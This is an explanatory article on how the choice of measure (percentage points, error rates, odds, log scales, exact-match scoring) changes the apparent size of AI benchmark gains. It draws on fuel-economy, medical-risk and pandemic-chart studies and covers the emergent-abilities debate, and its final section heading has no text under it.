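# Single Headline Indicators of AI Capability and Risk, and How the Choice of Measure Changes the Apparent Size of a Change

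## What a headline indicator is, and how one change can have several sizes

A headline indicator is one number that people use in public to sum up how capable or how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, or how that is changing. It may be the share of exam questions that an AI model answers correctly, the length of the programming jobs it can finish, the rate at which it misbehaves, or the probability that experts give to a catastrophe. Most capability figures start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers run on one model after another. Some are composite indices, computed from several measures by a stated rule.

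Executives, investors and regulators all use these numbers. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes technology executives reciting to shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart of the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or speeding up, AI companies try to outdo one another on it, and optimists and people who fear a catastrophe both cite it as proof of their views. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks also inform policy, regulation and companies' decisions about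 which models to deploy.

Most of these readers want to know how much better, faster or riskier AI has become. But the same change can have several sizes, all correctly computed.

### One percentage point

Suppose a model answers 98% of the questions on a benchmark correctly, and its successor answers 99%. The score has risen by 1 percentage point (99 − 98), or about 1% in relative terms (99 ÷ 98 = 1.01). But the error rate has halved, from 2% to 1%. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have slightly more than doubled, from 49 (98 ÷ 2) to 99 (99 ÷ 1). Someone who gives the model many tasks will now see one failure in every 100 on average, instead of one in every 50.

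A rise from 50% to 51% on the same benchmark looks quite different:

| Measure | From 98% to 99% | From 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +1 | +1 |
| Relative change in the score | +1% | +2% |
| Error rate | 2% to 1% (−50%) | 50% to 49% (−2%) |
| Odds of success | 49 to 99 (+102%) | 1 to 1.04 (+4%) |
| Tasks per failure, on average | 50 to 100 (+100%) | 2 to 2.04 (+2%) |

The two rises are equal in points, and the lower one is larger as a relative change in the score. In the remaining rows, the lower rise is a very small change, while the upper one is a halving or a doubling.

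The right row depends on what the model is for. A user with 1,000 separate, equally valuable questions gets ten more right answers from either rise, so percentage points are the fair measure for that user. Another user may have a job of 100 steps that must all succeed. If the steps fail independently, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing the job from 13% to 37%. Raising the rate from 50% to 51% leaves that chance at practically zero.

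### Ceilings, curves and axes

Percent correct is a bounded measure, so scores have less room to rise as models approach 100%, whatever is happening to the models themselves. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that further gains barely show. For example, MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits that was once widely used to test machine-learning methods. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, and researchers regard the problem as more or less solved. Akhtar and colleagues test for saturation statistically by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error that comes from using a finite set of questions. By this test, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks show saturation.

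On a test of 1,000 questions, the rise from 98% to 99% is a difference of about 1.8 standard errors, just under the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require before they call a difference statistically significant. Mistakes in the answer key add to the uncertainty. METR (2026), in notes on the limits of its own chart, points out that broken or mislabelled tasks could hold a benchmark at 98%, in which case no model would score 99%, however good it was. The doubled odds may therefore reflect a much more reliable model or a handful of lucky answers.

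An unbounded measure can grow without limit. Odds are unbounded at the top: they climb towards infinity as failures disappear. Their logarithm, the log-odds, is unbounded in both directions, with zero at a success rate of 50%, positive values above it and negative values below. The logistic curve leads back from log-odds, *x*, to a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When *x* goes from 0 to 1, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%, but when *x* goes from 4 to 5, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Measured in log-odds, the two steps are equal, although the first adds 23 percentage points and the second about 1.

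If three models released a year apart score 50%, 90% and 99%, the same results can show progress slowing, holding nearly steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. In percentage points, the gain falls from 40 to 9. In log-odds, the scores are 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the gain is nearly constant. In odds, the scores are 1, 9 and 99, so the gain rises from 8 to 90.

A chart's axis can have the same effect as a formula. Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 to 10 is therefore the same as the distance from 10 to 100, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. METR's chart is usually drawn this way. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of its values, measured by how long the tasks take humans: about 30 seconds for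 GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a linear axis 18 centimetres tall, with 12 hours at the top, GPT-4 would be one millimetre above the bottom and o1 one centimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same height that starts at 30 seconds, GPT-4 would be more than a quarter of the way up. Both charts are accurate, but experiments with fuel economy, medical risk and pandemic charts suggest that readers will interpret them differently.

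### What kind of scale

Some of these sizes mean more than others, depending on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, and on a ratio scale, multiples do too.

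Temperature can be measured on a scale where only differences are meaningful or on one where multiples are too. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the three values are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The ratio is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit because each scale has its own arbitrary zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so multiples on it are meaningful, and the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is an increase of 3.5% on that scale.

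Stevens pointed out that a scale is not even an interval scale if it serves its purpose just as well after all its values are squared or cubed. A leaderboard of AI models fails this test, since squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes leaderboard rankings as ordinal, and puts energy consumption and training time on ratio scales. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from an item response model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. It is disputed whether any AI measure now in use has units of that quality.

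Percent correct is a ratio scale for counting right answers, since 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. But people nearly always want it to measure mathematical ability, and it is not a ratio scale for that. A pupil with 80 right answers is not twice as good at mathematics as a pupil with 40.

### From the score to what people care about

Getting from a score to that second reading takes two steps, first from the score to the thing tested, such as skill at a certain kind of mathematics problem, and then from the thing tested to what people care about. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers have little interest in a system's result on any particular mathematics test. They want to know whether it can do mathematics, and so whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

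Inferring the thing tested from the score is mostly a statistical problem. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the inference is justified if the developer has not trained the model on the test questions, the questions are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. These conditions justify conclusions only about new questions of the same kind.

Researchers have borrowed the term construct validity from psychology for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how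 well a model handles large numbers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models kept improving at tasks that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The order of models can stay the same through both steps under fairly weak conditions. If more skill always brings a higher score and always makes a model more useful, then the model with the higher score is also the more useful one, even if neither relation is a straight line. Comparing differences requires much more, because both relations must be straight lines or their bends must cancel out. Comparing multiples also requires the lines to pass through zero, so that a score of zero means no skill. But a score of zero may only mean that every question was too hard.

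The evidence mostly supports this. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that in image recognition, model rankings carried over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. For language models, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested a method that predicts missing benchmark results from known ones. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least two points, the method ranked them correctly 88% of the time, rising to 92% when the gap was at least five points.

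This is only a tendency. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks meant to capture similar skills can rank language models in contradictory ways. One likely reason is that some models have seen more material resembling the test than others. Rankings are more reliable when the gaps between models are large or the models come from different generations.

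Even when nobody doubts which model is better, the size of the difference is less certain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the model was clearly better than its predecessors but that it was hard to say by how much. That uncertainty is about inferring the tested ability from the score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the gap between tests and actual work by comparing task lengths extrapolated from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. It is debatable whether the two kinds of task are comparable, but the gap is far too large to ignore when using the chart to estimate hours of work.

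### Transformation, selection and reference point

A change can look larger or smaller in a headline depending on how someone transforms it, what they count, or which reference point or denominator they choose.

Transformations are the most harmless, because a reader who knows the formula can undo them. Examples include converting points to odds, odds to log-odds, or a linear axis to a logarithmic one. The models stay in the same order as long as the formula always turns a higher value into a higher value.

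The choice of questions on a benchmark also affects the apparent size of a change, and no formula can undo that effect. If 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions can be solved with the same trick, a model that learns the trick may gain 60 points at once. On a 100-question test with only two such questions, it would gain 2. Changing the mix of questions can also reverse the ranking of two models with different strengths. The mix is not always chosen carefully. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their tasks only from datasets that were easy to obtain.

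The denominator is the easiest of these to overlook. On a test of 1,000 questions, the rise from 98% to 99% means ten more correct answers. Those ten are about 1% of the 980 questions that the old model got right and 50% of the 20 that it got wrong, so "up 1%" and "errors halved" can describe the same change. Counts of harm have the same problem. If incidents with AI systems double in a year while use of the systems triples, the number of incidents per use falls by a third. A reader who has only the change in the count or only the change in the rate cannot work out the other.

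## How readers judge size: fuel economy, medical risk and pandemic charts

A reader who knows the baseline and the formula can convert one of these sizes into another, but few readers do. In experiments on cars, medicines and epidemics, many people relied on the number or picture they saw, and judged the same change differently when researchers presented it in another form.

### Miles per gallon

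Americans measure a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). But a driver who covers a fixed distance each year pays for gallons, so the useful figure is the reciprocal, gallons per mile. Over 10,000 miles, a car that gets *m* miles per gallon burns 10,000/*m* gallons. Replacing it with a more efficient car saves this many gallons:

$$10{,}000\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{old}}}-\frac{1}{m_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

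Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 mpg cuts fuel use from 1,000 gallons to 500, while going from 25 to 50 mpg cuts it from 400 to 200. The first change saves more fuel, even though the second is larger in mpg and both double the mpg. Even going from 12 to 14 mpg saves more (119 gallons) than going from 28 to 40 (107 gallons).

In 2008, two researchers at Duke University published three experiments on whether people notice this. In the first, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

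| Replacement | Gain in mpg | Gallons saved | True rank | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 mpg | 16 | 94.1 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 18 to 28 mpg | 10 | 198.4 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 42 to 48 mpg | 6 | 29.8 | 5 | 3.29 |
| 16 to 20 mpg | 4 | 125.0 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 22 to 24 mpg | 2 | 37.9 | 4 | 4.86 |

The average ranks follow the gain in mpg exactly. Sixty percent of the students ranked all five pairs that way, 10% ranked them by proportional improvement, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved.

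The second experiment asked 74 college participants how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a $20,000 car that gets 15 mpg. The prices from 62% of them best fit a straight line in mpg, and the prices from only 15% best fit the actual fuel savings. On average they offered too little for improvements to 19 and 25 mpg, and too much for an improvement to 55.

The third experiment tested a remedy on 171 people aged 18 to 75, recruited from a national pool. They chose a plan for a town with 100 vehicles that get 15 mpg and 100 that get 34 mpg, each driven 10,000 miles a year. Replacing the first group with 19-mpg hybrids would save 14,035 gallons a year, and replacing the second with 44-mpg hybrids would save 6,684. Of the people who saw the figures only in mpg, 25% chose the better plan, compared with 64% of those who also saw them in gallons per 100 miles.

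"Tasks per failure", one of the measures of AI reliability in the previous section, has the same structure as miles per gallon. A rise from 50 to 100 looks much larger than a rise from 2 to 2.04, but both prevent about one failure per 100 tasks.

### Relative and absolute risk

Medicine has the largest body of evidence, because doctors can describe a treatment's benefit in several standard ways. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review from an international network that assesses medical research, explains three of them with an osteoporosis drug. Over three years, 10% of people break a hip without the drug and 5% do with it. The relative risk reduction is 50%, and the absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), meaning that 20 people must take the drug for three years to prevent one fracture.

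A Cochrane review pooled 35 studies of how people respond to the same benefit presented with different statistics. On average, participants perceived a benefit as larger when they saw the relative reduction in risk than when they saw the absolute reduction, by 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79), and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations (0.51 to 0.81). The difference in perceived size was greater between the relative reduction and the number needed to treat, at 1.15 standard deviations. Participants also perceived a benefit as clearly larger when they saw the absolute reduction than when they saw the number needed to treat, but found the two about equally persuasive. Health professionals and consumers responded in much the same way.

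A mail survey by researchers in Geneva shows how large the effect can be. They described a hypothetical trial comparing an old drug with a new one to 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients, and randomly varied the description. The new drug had more side effects than the old one in every version.

| Description of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
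|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die, against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The survival and mortality figures carry the same information, just as a benchmark score and its error rate do, but responses to them differed by about 16 percentage points. If we take the judgement of people who saw all three descriptions as the standard, responses to the mortality figures came closest, the survival figures made the drug look too weak, and the relative reduction made it look too strong.

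Format can also change what people say they would do. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily statin for $50 a month. The statin would lower their ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 30%. Of those shown the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the groups shown one of five absolute formats. An earlier pilot with 770 people, *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects on Patient Choice Be Evaluated?*, found a similar gap, with 86% choosing the drug compared with 60% to 69%.

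Before showing any figures, Carling and colleagues also asked participants how much they minded heart disease, the cost of the statin and taking a pill every day. In every group, people who worried more about heart disease were more likely to choose the statin. But the relative figure raised the share who chose it by about 20 percentage points at low, middling and high levels of concern. Confidence in the decision was about the same in all groups. A lack of schooling cannot explain the result, as 63% of participants had at least 17 years of education.

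A more recent review of 101 studies of lay readers, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), found similar results. Of 17 findings on whether a relative reduction produces a stronger intention to act than absolute figures do, 14 showed the effect and three showed no statistically significant difference. Pictures can also make a difference look larger, as when a row of ten icons for ten affected people appears alone rather than among 90 icons for unaffected people.

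The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people judge it. In a 1978 experiment, researchers told some participants that driving without a seat belt carried a 0.00001 chance of a disabling injury on each trip, and told others that the chance was 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The two figures describe the same risk for someone who makes about 40,000 trips in that time. Participants who saw the 50-year figure were more cautious.

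The relative figure can still be correct, and patients may find it easier to use than the alternatives. *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat* (2003) gave 357 patients the baseline risk of an invented disease and asked which of two drugs provided more benefit. Among patients shown relative reductions, 60% answered correctly, compared with 42% of those shown absolute reductions and 30% of those shown numbers needed to treat. But many patients who could identify the better drug could not work out the size of its benefit. Only 21% of the relative group and 17% of the absolute group correctly calculated how a drug would change the baseline risk.

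### The contraceptive-pill warning of 1995

In October 1995, the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills, newer brands containing gestodene or desogestrel, doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, treats the episode as a standard example of a relative risk causing needless alarm. The risk had risen only from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000.

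Official figures agree. A written answer in Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, put the incidence of blood clots at about 15 cases per 100,000 women a year on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. About 1.5 million women were taking the newer pills, according to a Hansard debate the same month. If all of them had been on the older pills, there would have been about 225 fewer cases a year.

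The word "doubled" also depends on comparing newer pills with older ones. The European medicines regulator (EMA, 2001) estimated 5 to 10 cases a year per 100,000 women who took no combined pill, and 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. So the risk on a newer pill was twice that on an older one, three to six times that of taking no combined pill, and half that of a pregnancy. The comparison with pregnancy was highly relevant to a woman who might stop taking the pill and become pregnant.

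Many women stopped taking the pills or changed brands. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) found in *Health Information and Health Outcomes* that conception rates rose by more than 7% in the five months after the warning.

Gigerenzer argues that there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. That is plausible but cannot be tested. The official message also gave more context than the usual account suggests. According to a statement in Hansard (1995), its key points were that the risk was still roughly half that of pregnancy and that women should keep taking the pill until they had seen a doctor. The reassuring comparison with pregnancy was public from the first day, but it did not prevent the scare.

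In 1999 the Medicines Control Agency lowered the official estimate from a doubling of risk to a 1.7-fold increase. Researchers still disagreed over whether the newer pills carried any extra risk. That same year the Department of Health again allowed doctors to offer them as a first choice, as Mayor (1999) reported in *Department of Health changes advice on third generation pills*.

### Logarithmic axes and exponential growth

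In 2020, COVID-19 charts brought logarithmic axes to a mass audience, and several teams tested how people read them. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart correctly compared the deaths in two different weeks, against 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions, and the axis affected how worried people were and which policies they preferred.

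That question is easier to answer on a linear axis, where the number of deaths in a week is the height the curve climbs. The logarithmic axis would have been better for asking whether growth was slowing, because a slowdown appears there as a bend in a straight line.

In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2020) also studied how people judge growth. People who saw logarithmic charts predicted the increase in cases less accurately, thought the disease less dangerous and supported measures against it less. A short lesson on linear and logarithmic axes reduced these effects but did not remove them.

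Not every experiment found that the choice of scale affects opinions. Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*. The evidence that scale affects what people read from a chart is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects which policies they support. Participants in these studies had already heard a great deal about the pandemic from other sources, so one more chart may have had little effect on their opinions.

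Linear axes also have a problem, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to extend rapidly growing series by intuition, from both numbers and graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. The error was larger for faster-growing series, and explaining exponential growth to participants did not help.

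Errors of that size are easy to make. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. After one year it is 8, an increase of 7. Someone who expects another 7 in each of the next two years will predict 22 at the end of the third year, but the quantity will have doubled nine times and reached 512.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same bias among Americans, who tended to perceive the spread of the virus as linear. Those whom the researchers told to avoid the error gave higher estimates of growth and supported social distancing more, whereas instruction had not helped the participants in 1975.

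### Whether a baseline or a second format helps

The obvious remedy is to give readers the baseline or a second measure. The fuel experiment supports this, and so does the Geneva survey, where adding the absolute figures to the relative one lowered the doctors' ratings from 94% to 70%. Readers need the baseline to work out the absolute size of a relative change. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* gives the example of a 50% reduction in risk, which saves 50 lives in every 1,000 if the baseline risk is 10%, but only 5 if it is 1%.

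However, the same article cites studies in which patients and members of the public overestimated a relative reduction even when they had the baseline. Dentists made the same mistake in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*. In the trial, 4% of untreated patients with gum disease would lose several teeth, and treatment would reduce that risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Treatment would therefore prevent this loss in 1 or 2 patients in every 100, but many dentists thought the number was 25 or 50. Slightly fewer dentists got the answer wrong when they saw absolute numbers, but most still did.

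How well readers understand a relative change depends partly on how the baseline is written. In experiments with 1,234 laypeople, more participants understood the change when the baseline was a frequency, such as 40 in 1,000, than when it was a percentage. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that differences are easier to calculate from rates such as 12 in 100 than from percentages, and that adding a graphic helps. Most of the other evidence on how well people understand differences was weak or insufficient.

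Giving readers more figures does not always help them. In the 2003 study of 357 patients, one group received the relative and absolute reductions together with the number needed to treat. In that group, 43% identified the better drug, about the same as with the absolute reduction alone, and 7% could calculate the drug's effect. Adding a second format can make readers' judgements less extreme without making the arithmetic easier.

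*Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* notes that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. Reviews of published trials have found that only 8% to 20% do so, and that the absolute effect is missing more often than the relative one.

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions or hypothetical choices. None of the comparisons in Cochrane's review measured actual behaviour, and none of its studies involved policymakers. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed readers the same AI progress chart or AI risk figure in two equivalent forms. Presenting a change on a logarithmic axis or as a halved error rate would probably affect readers' judgement too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

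## Sudden or gradual: the dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have long argued about whether emergent abilities reflect large changes or changes that only look large in one format. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, and collected dozens of examples. In a typical case, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and larger models did much better.

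One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues stressed that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, the same may be true of dangerous abilities, and a developer could train a hazardous model without seeing any warning signs in earlier models.

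### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford University, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models had improved steadily and that the scoring rule had produced the jump.

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of characters. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a mark only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

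$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^L$$

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that a token is right | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The first step, from 0.50 to 0.80, is the largest gain in per-token accuracy but adds only 11 points to the score, while the last step, from 0.90 to 0.99, adds 55. Models whose per-token accuracy improved steadily would therefore seem to improve very little at first and then suddenly improve a lot.

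There is good reason to expect steady improvement per token. Developers track a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As models grow, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a simple version of that curve, with *N* parameters and positive constants *c* and *a*:

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}, \qquad p = e^{-\text{loss}}, \qquad p^L = e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$$

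Every step in this chain is smooth, so the score can shoot up without any abrupt change inside the model.

In published results for three-digit addition, progress with model size speeds up on one measure and slows down on another. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite exact-match accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracies per digit are 22%, 43% and 93%. Each doubling of model size added about 6 percentage points to exact-match accuracy between the first two models and about 19 between the second and third. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13.

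The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. Errors may cluster on hard questions, which would make the exact-match score higher than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model that gets 90% of its tokens right could get 90% of its ten-token answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

Jumps can have causes other than compounding. On a multiple-choice question with two options, a model whose probability of choosing the right answer rises from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks. Small tests can also miss early progress, since a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. There may also be few large models to test. GPT-3, for example, had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a chart of its results could not show whether performance rose gradually or suddenly between those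 sizes.

### Schaeffer's tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

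*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In hand-labelled data from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list that Wei published in 2022, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, because a metric used for most of the tasks would account for most of the cases even if it were no more likely than others to show emergence.

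A direct comparison avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only three tasks, one of which had not shown emergence under the original metric either.

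Finally, the Stanford team deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one family of small networks, accuracy at reading single handwritten digits rose steadily with network size. When a network earned credit only for reading every digit in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. In another family, which reconstructed photographs, error fell steadily with size, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

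These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every reported jump. The paper explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in public, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned in their 2022 paper that exact match could make many small improvements look like emergence, and showed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they did not think this was the whole explanation, because scores on three tasks jumped on every metric that BIG-Bench offered, including several that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that scores on some partial-credit metrics can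 also change abruptly. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, two standard partial-credit metrics, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

Berti and colleagues object to the replacement metric as well. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 may be only one token away from the right answer even though it is wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of their larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks smooth. That axis is reasonable for checking the formula, because the logarithm of $p^L$ is *L* times the logarithm of *p*, but it is a poor way to show how much more useful the larger model is.

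Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) posed a more serious challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and plotted performance on 12 datasets against training loss instead of model size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), performance stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

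The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they showed that the models were only becoming less confident in wrong answers, not better at finding the right one. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). The models they tested started out worse than that and only reached 0.75 around the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability is growing smoothly.

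Du and colleagues found, however, that performance rose gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. Nobody could extrapolate that rise from the flat part of the curve, so their result supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they are sudden.

The sceptics later found a limit to their own remedy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The log-probability of the correct answer was closely correlated with training compute. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions, but for only 40% after they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, as any multiple-choice score must.

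The reason is that wrong options also gain and lose probability as models grow. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only other option 1%, with the rest going to text that is not an option. The right answer then has two-thirds of the two options' combined probability. If the wrong option rises to 4%, that share falls to one-third, even though the right answer's probability is still 2%. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it did not make the results predictable again.

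### When the whole task is what counts

Even if a jump comes entirely from the scoring rule, the rule may be the right one. A payment sent to an account number with nine of ten digits correct does not reach the right person. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about unscrambling words, for which they considered exact match the only sensible metric.

The same is true of jobs whose steps must all succeed, like the 100-step job in the first section. On ten-step jobs, a system whose success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99 goes from hardly worth trying to usually successful. That change is real even if the improvement per step is steady.

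*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of measure with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The other wants an agent to handle the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, which is closer to what METR's time horizon measures. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but task length has no maximum, so the two engineers can disagree about how much a new model has improved.

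Their version of the formula also predicts a slowdown after the jump. When errors are rare, the failure rate on the whole task is about *L* times the loss per token, so halving the failure rate requires halving the loss. By one standard estimate, that takes about 90 times as much training computation. Going from 90% to 95% on a long task may therefore take much more computation than the earlier, steeper rise.

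The success rate per step is more useful for forecasting than the success rate on whole jobs. At a success rate of 0.80 per step, a system completes only about one in 70,000 jobs of 50 steps, so a test of whole jobs would almost certainly record no successes. Measuring the steps would reveal progress much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics for this purpose, or much larger tests where only an all-or-nothing metric is suitable.

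### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

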